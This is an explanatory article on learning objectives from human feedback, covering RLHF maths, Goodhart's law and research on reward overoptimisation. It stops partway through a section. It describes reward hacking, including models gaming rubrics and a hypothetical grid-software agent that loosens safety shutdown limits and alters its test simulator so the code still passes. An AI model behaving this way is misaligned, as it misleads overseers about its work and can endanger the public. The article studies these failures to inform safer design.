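# Value learning with uncertain objectives and noisy or corrupt human feedback

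## What it means to learn an objective from people

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to get a machine to infer what people want from evidence such as the choices they make and their judgements of the machine's work. It addresses what researchers call the specification problem, which is that a machine that optimises needs a target, but nobody can write one down for most of the tasks people would like to hand over. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The programmer must turn "clean" into a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly fits will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone.

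### Utilities, rewards and policies

The field's vocabulary comes from economics and control engineering. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person prefers. A household might put a warm house with a small bill at 10, a warm house with a large bill at 6 and a cold house at 0. A reward function scores what a machine does, step by step or output by output. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the example of a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation, such as "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise".

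The expected value of a policy is its average reward, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If mild and cold days are equally likely, a policy that earns 50 on mild days and 30 on cold ones has an expected value of 40. Regret is the difference between the true reward the best policy would have earned and the true reward the chosen policy earns; if the best policy averages 55, the regret here is 15. Bayesian updating revises probabilities in light of new evidence. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a household is equally likely to prefer 66°F or 70°F, and somebody turns the dial up. If people who prefer 70°F do that four times as often as people who prefer 66°F, the probability that the household prefers 70°F rises from 50% to 80%.

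Representing preferences as numbers needs justification, and the usual one is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's choices among gambles are consistent in a few specified ways (for example, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then the person acts as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function. The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales. Real people may not meet these conditions. Lambert notes that measured preferences may not be transitive, that they drift with experience, and that the way a screen displays the options changes what people pick. Most of the theory still assumes a utility function, because it gives a definite meaning to the claim that a machine has misjudged someone's preferences.

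The most important distinction is between the true objective and a proxy. The true objective is what the people concerned want, on reflection, whether or not anyone can write it down. A proxy is the measurable or learned function that a system optimises in its place. For the thermostat, the true objective is a comfortable household with a tolerable bill, and the proxy is the reading of one sensor in the hall. A lamp next to the sensor would raise the reading without making the household more comfortable. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the difference between true and proxy reward the "proxy gap", and count a proxy as misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective.

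When outcomes are uncertain, however, a proxy needs more than the right order. Suppose three outcomes have true values 0, 6 and 10, and a proxy scores them 0, 1 and 10, which preserves their order. Under the true objective, getting the middle outcome for certain (6) is better than a coin toss between the extremes (expected value 5). Under the proxy, the coin toss is better, 5 to 1. A useful proxy must therefore also get the spacing between values roughly right. How much error is acceptable depends on how hard the system optimises. This is the subject of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal under optimisation.

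### Training on comparisons

The standard way to learn a proxy from people is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Learning from human ratings and rankings is an older idea, but Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, made it work with deep neural networks. They trained simulated robots and Atari game players without giving the learning algorithm the reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and said which they preferred, taking three to five seconds per pair. One neural network learned to predict their answers while a second learned to behave in ways the first scored highly, and the contractors kept judging clips of the new behaviour. People judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody had a good reward formula.

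For language models, the procedure starts with a model that already writes fluent text. Developers first train it to imitate example answers, which produces the starting policy. People then choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that developers switch to comparisons at this stage because qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate, and because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A reward model, which is a proxy learned from these comparisons, scores answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to score well. By Lambert's account, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this procedure, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on 31,000.

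Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons. It makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between their rewards, through the logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A has reward 1.5 and answer B has 0.5, the difference is 1, and the probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), which is about 1 / 1.37, or 73%. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and 95% when A's reward is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

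Fitting the reward model runs this in reverse, adjusting the rewards to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31, about four times as large, if the person chose B, which the model considered less likely.

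Only differences between the fitted rewards affect the predictions. Adding 100 to every reward leaves each prediction the same, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own. The size of a difference reflects how consistently people agree on which answer is better. A gap of 1 means that people pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, whatever is at stake. A trivial flaw that everyone notices therefore produces a larger gap than a serious flaw that most people miss.

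The plain model also implies that people almost never err when one option is much better than the other. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and assumed instead that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of someone picking the better option never exceeds 95%.

The last stage trains the policy for high reward, but with a penalty for straying from its starting behaviour. The reward model has seen only a limited sample of answers, and, as Liu and colleagues point out, a policy that drifts far enough may exploit its weaknesses instead of improving. The measure of straying is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the probability under the new policy, divide it by the probability under the starting policy, and take the logarithm; then average over the answers that the new policy produces. The result is zero if the two policies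 behave identically, and it grows quickly when the new policy favours answers that the old one would hardly ever have given. Write π for the new policy, π₀ for the starting one, x for a prompt and y for an answer. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

E stands for expected value, the sum runs over possible answers, and the KL term is likewise an average over prompts. The number λ sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting policy. Lambert derives the exact solution: the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r(x, y)/λ) and rescales. In the earlier example, answers A and B have rewards of 1.5 and 0.5. If the starting policy gives each half the time, then at λ = 1 the trained policy gives A 73% of the time, exactly as often as people prefer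 it. The share rises to 88% at λ = 0.5 and above 99.99% at λ = 0.1. With a low enough λ, a small difference in reward makes the policy give A almost every time, even though there is no new evidence that A is better. An answer with zero probability under the starting policy stays at zero for any λ.

So λ controls optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the system selects for high proxy scores. The penalty makes sense when the comparisons came from answers close to the starting policy's own, because the reward model is most reliable there. But the penalty contains no information about the true objective, so it penalises a real improvement as much as an exploit equally far from the starting policy.

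### The same rule as a model of a person

Comparisons are only one kind of evidence. People also act, and their actions say something about what they want. The common model of a person who acts sensibly but imperfectly is the "Boltzmann-rational" one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for any set of options:

P(choosing c) = exp(β · V(c)) / Σ exp(β · V(c′))

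Here the sum runs over all the options c′. V is the value of an option to the person. For a finished output, this is its reward; for an action, it is the total reward to expect from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. β measures how rational the person is. Suppose turning a dial up is worth 2 to someone, leaving it alone 1 and turning it down 0. At β = 1, the model predicts these choices 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. At β = 3, it predicts the best option 95% of the time, and at β = 0, each option is equally likely.

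With only two options, dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(β · V(A)) gives 1 / (1 + e^−β(V(A) − V(B))), which is the Bradley-Terry formula when β = 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses "Bradley-Terry" as the name for the Boltzmann model applied to pairs. A reward model trained on comparisons therefore includes a simple theory of how people choose, even if its developers don't think of it that way.

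Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule from the assumption that we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average. The rule is then the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the one that assumes least beyond that. It also lets us treat very different kinds of behaviour as choices among options, even when the options are implicit. When somebody switches a robot off, the implicit options were to stop it or to let it carry on, so the press is evidence that its planned course was worse than stopping. A machine can use each such choice in a Bayesian update over possible reward functions.

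The accuracy of the update depends on the assumed β. Suppose a household likes warmth, and a learner starts with 50% on that hypothesis and 50% on the opposite one. Under each hypothesis, turning the thermostat dial the preferred way is worth 1 more than turning it the other way. Somebody then knocks the dial down by accident. A learner that assumes β = 1 lowers the probability of the correct hypothesis to 27%, which a few more observations can repair. A learner that assumes β = 5 lowers it to under 1%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) likewise reports, from theory and experiment, that overestimating how rational people are is particularly harmful to reward inference, and that estimating β from the person's own behaviour helps to avoid this.

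### Write it down, learn it, learn how to learn it

*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, sets out the logic behind three successive responses to the specification problem. In the oldest, a programmer writes down a reward function and the machine maximises it, so any error in the function carries over into the machine's behaviour. Since no one can supply a perfect function, the second response is to have the machine learn the objective. It treats the objective as unknown, keeps track of its uncertainty and reduces that uncertainty with evidence from people. RLHF is a rough version of this, since it learns from people but usually produces a single best-fitting reward model and discards the uncertainty.

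Demski objects that the original difficulty comes back one level up. A learning procedure needs its own fixed criterion of success, which somebody has to write. In RLHF, this criterion is the Bradley-Terry penalty, along with all its assumptions about how choices relate to wants. If the criterion is wrong, more data makes the system fit the wrong thing more closely. The third response is therefore to learn how to learn. For the thermostat, writing the objective down means fixing 70°F at the factory. Learning it means inferring a temperature from how people turn the dial. Learning how to learn it means being able to discover that a toddler made half of the turns, and to revise how turns are interpreted. Demski proposes that the system learn at every such level and treat no level's criterion as final. It is a serious question whether such a system could get started at all, since people can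 comment directly on only a few levels. The proposal depends on lessons from one level carrying over to others.

### How developers set objectives in 2026

Current practice mixes the first two responses. Lambert's account, revised in November 2026, describes human comparisons as one ingredient among several. A human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent, so AI judges now supply much of the feedback. They may work from a list of written principles or from a rubric, which is a checklist for one prompt. A rubric for a request to suggest five museum exhibits might require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture, and include clear writing as a softer criterion. In mathematics and programming, developers reward answers that pass an automatic check. In several recent recipes, developers train specialist models,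 each on its own rewards, and then distil them into one model, which therefore has no single reward function that could be called its objective.

Each of these signals is still a proxy. Wang and colleagues observe that using an AI judge makes the target a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values, and that automatic checks reward the final answer regardless of how the model reached it.

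Developers have also returned to writing objectives down, now in prose. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, it relies more on principles than on rigid rules, but keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on help with bioweapons. Azar also reports that Anthropic uses it directly in training to create synthetic data and rank responses. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes that company's equivalent as a target for training and evaluation, and explicitly not as a claim that its models already comply. In both cases, developers have to turn the prose into examples, rankings or scores before it can change a model, and each conversion can introduce a proxy for the intended objective. Lambert calls it a major unknown how much effort developers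 put into making their models follow such documents.

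## How strong optimisation separates a proxy from its goal

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in his 1975 writing on monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why the measure fails or how much optimisation makes it fail, or distinguishes a proxy that becomes useless from one that becomes harmful.

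### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways the link between proxy and goal can fail. Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but worse than their height suggests.

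In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to a region where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, wind speed rises with height near the ground, but the pattern changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere, so someone who extrapolates from low masts will misjudge the wind speed at very high ones.

Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Test scores normally reflect learning, but a teacher who alters the recorded scores changes the measure without changing what students have learned. Similarly, the lamp beside the thermostat's sensor raises the temperature reading without warming the room.

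Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras.

These mechanisms often occur together, but they call for different remedies. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and plan A scores 4 on a test whose error also has variance 1. Its expected true value is 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2. Plan B scores 3 on a test with error variance 0.2, so its expected true value is 3/(1 + 0.2) = 2.5, and it is the better choice. This correction requires knowing how the errors are distributed. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the errors that matter occur in cases nobody has examined yet.

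### When the score is true value plus error

Most of the mathematics starts from the equation proxy = true value + error. If the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, a plan's expected true value is half its proxy score, with both measured from their averages. When both variances are 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 such plans has a proxy score of about 4.6 on average and a true value of about 2.3. The plan with the highest true value averages about 3.2. Selecting by proxy therefore loses some true value, but choosing from more plans still raises the expected true value of the plan selected.

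The result depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, they become rare very quickly. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of incomes or financial returns, the probability of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises.

To score at least 10, a plan worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and a plan worth 0 needs an error of at least 10. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, the first is almost 15,000 times as likely as the second, so nearly all the plans that reach 10 are worth 1. If the probability of an error above x is instead x⁻³, the better plan is only 1.37 times as likely to reach 10 and 1.03 times as likely to reach 100. In this second case, an extreme score shows that a plan had a huge error but gives almost no information about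 its value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse several combinations of true-value and error distributions. With normal error, the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring plans goes to zero, but extremely slowly, as the score threshold rises. When true values lie between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the borderline case, true value improves at first and then levels off, because raising the threshold further removes the same proportion of plans at every level of true value. With power-law error, such as x⁻³, true value rises, peaks and falls back to where it started. Among the top-scoring plans, a higher score can even indicate a worse plan, with a correlation as low as −0.5.

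They also derive a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when the error follows a power law. If the proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.9, choosing from less than about the top half may be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. The rule applies only to their bounded, heavy-tailed case, but it shows that even a correlation of 0.9 may not make strong selection safe.

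If a proxy's error is independent of true value, a better plan is always at least as likely as a worse one to score above a given threshold. Selecting plans that pass the threshold may then bring no improvement, but it can't make the average selected plan worse than one picked at random. A proxy can favour bad plans only if its error depends on true value.

### A million plans

This can happen even to a proxy that looks excellent. Suppose an evaluator scores a million plans whose true values follow a standard normal distribution. Each score equals the plan's true value, except that a flaw in the evaluator adds 10 to the scores of 100 plans picked at random. The correlation between score and true value is 0.995, and a spot check of 1,000 plans has a 90% chance of containing no flawed scores.

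| Plans selected by score | Average score | Average true value | True value without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% (100,000 plans) | 1.76 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Top 0.1% (1,000 plans) | 4.06 | 3.06 | 3.37 |
| Top 0.01% (100 plans) | 10.0 | 0.0 | 3.96 |
| The single top plan | 12.5 | 2.5 | 4.86 |

All 100 flawed plans are in the top 10%, but they make up only one in a thousand of the plans there. They make up a tenth of the top 0.1%, which is still much better than average as a whole. The top 100 plans are all flawed, and they are no better than plans picked at random.

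The top-scoring plan is still somewhat good because every flawed plan got the same bonus. It is therefore also the best of the hundred flawed plans, and the best of a hundred random plans is worth about 2.5. Once every remaining candidate has the same error, further selection raises true value again. If a system draws n plans at random and keeps the highest-scoring one, the expected true value is about 2.9 at n = 1,000, falls to about 0.9 at n = 30,000, and recovers to 2.5 when the system searches all million.

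A small change makes the top plan bad. Suppose the flaw adds more to worse plans, say 10 minus twice the true value. This could happen if the evaluator rewards reassuring explanations and worse plans need more of them. A flawed plan's score is then 10 minus its true value, so the highest-scoring plan is the worst of the hundred, at about −2.5. The average for the top 100 is still zero, so checking only the average would miss the difference.

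El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selecting more strongly on a proxy can lower the expected true value without limit. In their construction, the proxy's error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, so the proxy would look equally reliable everywhere under ordinary checks. But the error has a slightly thicker tail for worse outcomes, so as selection tightens, the highest scores increasingly come from the worst outcomes.

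How the error depends on the goal can even reverse the usual rule that heavier-tailed errors do more damage. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study a goal whose true value is never negative and averages 1, with power-law errors that tend to be largest when the true value is small. In one version, plans that score above 20 have an expected true value of about 0.0025, and those that score above 100 about 0.0001. A lighter error tail makes true value fall faster here, because an extreme error then requires an even smaller true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that when both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, expected true value keeps rising with the score, whatever the correlation between goal and error.

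### Why a KL penalty does not prevent it

Developers use the KL penalty in RLHF to keep a policy close to its starting point, hoping this limits the damage from errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this fails when the error is heavy-tailed. A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while its true value is no higher than at the start.

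A policy can raise the average reward with little KL divergence by producing enormous errors very occasionally. With the x⁻³ error from before, one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000 under the starting policy. Suppose a new policy gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Since these errors average 1,500, this raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). A policy that instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times gains the same 15 with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the error were standard normal, gaining 15 would require at least 112.5 nats.

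KL divergence increases with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the size of the error grows faster than this logarithm, so rarer and larger errors yield more and more reward per unit of KL divergence. A hard cap on KL doesn't remove this incentive. Kwa and colleagues suggest picturing a system that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how severe each exploit is. Under a cap, it can make room for more severe exploits by exploiting the reward less often or by lowering the general quality of its answers. Once the exploits bring in most of the reward, the system loses less by lowering the quality.

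The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalised training is more likely to increase both reward and KL, which may still produce real improvement. Light-tailed or bounded rewards rule the problem out, but a bound can misrepresent the goal. For example, a trading system with capped rewards receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

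### Early experiments on overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true value falls. Measuring it requires knowing the true value, and human judgements are too expensive to collect at every step. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called it the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

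They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. With either method, the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted were

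best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, α describes how fast it rises initially, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. If α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples. It then falls to zero at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it and found that it held up to n = 60,000.

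Larger proxies and more training data made overoptimisation milder, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller one's. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It acted like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their training settings.

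They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers so long that this is no longer true. The gold model is only a substitute for people, and a proxy of the same design may share some of its errors. Their curves therefore don't measure any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

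In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used environments small enough to calculate the true reward exactly: grids, a cliff to avoid, random networks of states, and trees. They blended each true reward with a second, random one in varying proportions to make proxies at different distances from it, then increased the optimisation pressure step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. Because the reward functions were random, this figure can't be taken as the failure rate of carefully designed proxies.

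The paper's geometric explanation is more useful than the percentage. Consider a customer-service system with four minutes per reply. A unit of real help takes two minutes and a unit of reassuring phrases takes one. The true objective counts only the help, while the proxy counts both equally. At first, the quickest way to raise the proxy is to add equal amounts of both, so the true value rises too. The time runs out at 1.33 units of each. After that, cutting one unit of help frees time for two units of reassurance, which raises the proxy by 1. The system ends up with four units of reassurance and no help, so the proxy has risen from 2.67 to 4 while the true value has fallen from 1.33 to 0.

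In general, the possible policies form a many-sided solid, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in it. The proxy and true reward can rise together while the policy moves through the interior. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, and the direction that raises the proxy there may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each further face, but it is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

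Given an upper bound on that angle, Karwowski and colleagues can calculate when to stop optimising. Their rule prevented every decline in their tests, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Because the rule has to prevent a decline for every possible true reward within the angle, it often stops while the actual reward is still rising. Reward-model ensembles and quantilizers, which pick at random from the best options on a trusted list, also aim to keep most of the benefit of optimisation without its extremes.

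### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with a newer kind of reward, rubrics or checklists. In a run on medical questions, tested on a benchmark unlike the training data, proxy and gold scores rose together for about 240 training steps. The gold score then peaked at 31.2% and declined while the proxy climbed to 72%. After 600 steps the model was worse than at step 240. In a run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. A checklist is more explicit than a learned reward model, but the model being trained can evidently still learn to satisfy the items without improving its answers.

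*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models using best-of-n selection from up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The standard Bradley-Terry model gave the answers it selected the highest proxy scores of the three, but the gold model rated those answers lowest. A developer who chose the reward model that most raised its own scores would therefore have chosen the one whose answers the gold model rated lowest.

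Optimisation can also happen without training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an experiment by Wahi in which changing a prompt raised a model's score for matching the expected rationale from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had imitated the wording and was no more precise at finding defects.

### If many proxies survive, why do these fail?

Maximising an imperfect proxy does not always end up harming the goal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a proxy that overstates every true reward by the same constant is inaccurate but completely safe to maximise, because it ranks everything correctly. It also cites Khalaf and colleagues, who found conditions under which true value improves throughout, rises and then falls, declines immediately, or declines and then recovers. In four fifths of the cases that Karwowski and colleagues tested, true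 value did not rise and then fall.

The tail theorems also seem to give some reassurance about actual reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, by scoring 30,000 sequences of random text and 16,000 answers from a chat model. Most of the rewards looked approximately normal and none were clearly heavy-tailed. They then searched directly for text with an unusually high reward. The best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is far from what the KL theorem requires, which is enormous errors that can be reached with little KL divergence.

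Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the KL penalty makes true value grow without bound if true value has no upper limit and error is light-tailed and independent of true value. This seems to conflict with the results of Gao and colleagues, who used the same kind of reward model and saw true value fall.

One possible explanation is that the tests missed heavy tails. A flaw that affects one answer in 10,000 would probably show up among 16,000 samples, but a flaw that affects one in a million probably would not. The search for high-reward text covered only a tiny part of what a model could write. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

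They consider dependence between error and true value the better explanation, and the other evidence supports this view. In Gao and colleagues' account of answer length, the error depends on true value because it is greatest for answers that are too long to be good. In the customer-service example, the error can never exceed 4 and so has no heavy tail, but each minute spent on reassurance leaves one less for help. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that optimising a language model shifts it towards features such as length and a deferential tone, because these are easier to produce than better reasoning.

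An error can also depend on true value while averaging zero at every level of it. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true values are standard normal and the proxy is exact except for plans worth between −1 and 1, where it adds a normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from these middling plans, because very large errors are far more common than very large true values. They give the limiting true value as 0, while a direct calculation gives 1, the top of the noisy range. In either case, true value does not keep rising as optimisation gets stronger, even though the error is light-tailed and unbiased.

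Developers therefore need to know both the tails of a reward model and which outputs have the large errors. They can't identify those outputs from the reward scores without some independent measure of quality, so *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies how well a proxy's ranking matches true quality within a fixed pool of candidate answers.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) make the much stronger claim that harmful overoptimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. Since nobody can write down the true objective, nobody can measure the error's tail or calculate in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

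The evidence doesn't fully support the claim about the default. Maier and colleagues hold that avoiding harm requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, but when the two are independent and normally distributed, true value keeps rising even if their tails are equally thin. Only experiments can show how often real errors depend on true value in the harmful way, and those done so far cover a small range of systems. The claim about the breaking point is better supported. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak because they had a gold score for every answer, and the decline after step 240 in *Rubric Dropout* was visible only because the experimenters tracked a score that the model wasn't training on. Without such a score, developers can still collect fresh human judgements during training and stop when these become less favourable. This catches a decline only after it has begun,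 and only if people can tell that the answers are worse.

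## Whether a more detailed fixed objective would be safe

Once strong optimisation has exposed a flaw in a proxy, there is usually an obvious way to patch it. It is less clear whether patching ever leads to a fixed objective that a very capable system could safely maximise. Several mathematical models address how complete and accurate such an objective would have to be.

### Leaving things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine whose proxy objective covers only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. The person wants more of each attribute but has limited resources to divide among them. If the machine's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could lower that attribute a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score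 higher.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, none of which can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from the last two to the first two, the total first rises to 20, with all four at 5. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at 0, which gives a total of about 14.1, lower than at the start.

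The loss here is modest because of the floor at 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, because omitting an attribute whose worst value is tolerable does limited harm.

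An incomplete proxy would be safe if the machine could hold everything outside it constant. Any gain in the proxy would then be a gain in true utility, provided the proxy assigns the right values to the attributes it includes. However, the machine would have to preserve many attributes that nobody has listed. Another remedy is to update the proxy as the machine works, but then the objective would no longer be fixed.

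### Getting the trade-offs wrong

Listing every attribute people care about is not enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include all of these attributes but weigh them differently than people do. Maximising such a proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. The paper proves that every point on the frontier, including the one people like least, maximises some proxy of this kind. An agent running a restaurant that values both meals served and customer satisfaction might therefore serve as many meals as possible without satisfying any customers.

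In the recommender example, suppose a proxy includes all four attributes but weights revenue and engagement five times as heavily as the other two. Optimizing it leads to about 6.9 each for revenue and engagement and 1.4 each for the others. The total of 16.6 is barely better than the starting 16. Optimizing a more distorted proxy could put everything into revenue, for a total of 10.

A single wrong value can make a detailed objective unsafe. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches, which allow four settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. A proxy that copies the first three values but gives the crash 1.0 is wrong about one setting in four, and a machine that maximises it causes the crash. With 20 switches, a single such error would affect fewer than one setting in a million. They acknowledge that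 they have shown only that such proxies exist, and that calculating how likely training is to produce one would take further assumptions.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much a designer would have to communicate to get a safe proxy. In their model, an outcome is a whole history, which for a coding agent includes every future prompt, data file and log entry. The true reward gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. Before the machine learns about its environment, the designer encodes information about the true reward in a message, which determines the proxy. The machine then learns the environment completely and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They measure the proxy's information about the true reward as mutual information, the number of bits by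 which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. A message of fixed length needs at least that many bits.

Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between two reference values. The first, "contemporary value", is the best expected result of a policy that uses no information about the environment or the true reward. Marklund and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which would only fall over. They treat this as the value of the world before anyone deploys an AI. The second, "primordial value", is the best expected result when a fully capable machine maximises a reward function unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot might then rearrange the world into something unrecognisable because an arbitrary function scores it highly.

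Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and passing simulated safety tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted. A highly competent one could loosen the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and then alter the simulator so that the code still passes. This would create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could prohibit both tricks, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

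Their main theorem also uses the attainability of an outcome. This is the highest probability with which a machine that knows its environment could bring the outcome about, averaged over the environments it might face. Write a for the attainability of the most attainable outcome, T for the safety threshold, and q for the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. If the machine's expected true reward is at least T, then

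bits in the proxy ≥ D / a, where D = T · log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) · log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))

D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability T and one with probability q.

### Why the bits add up

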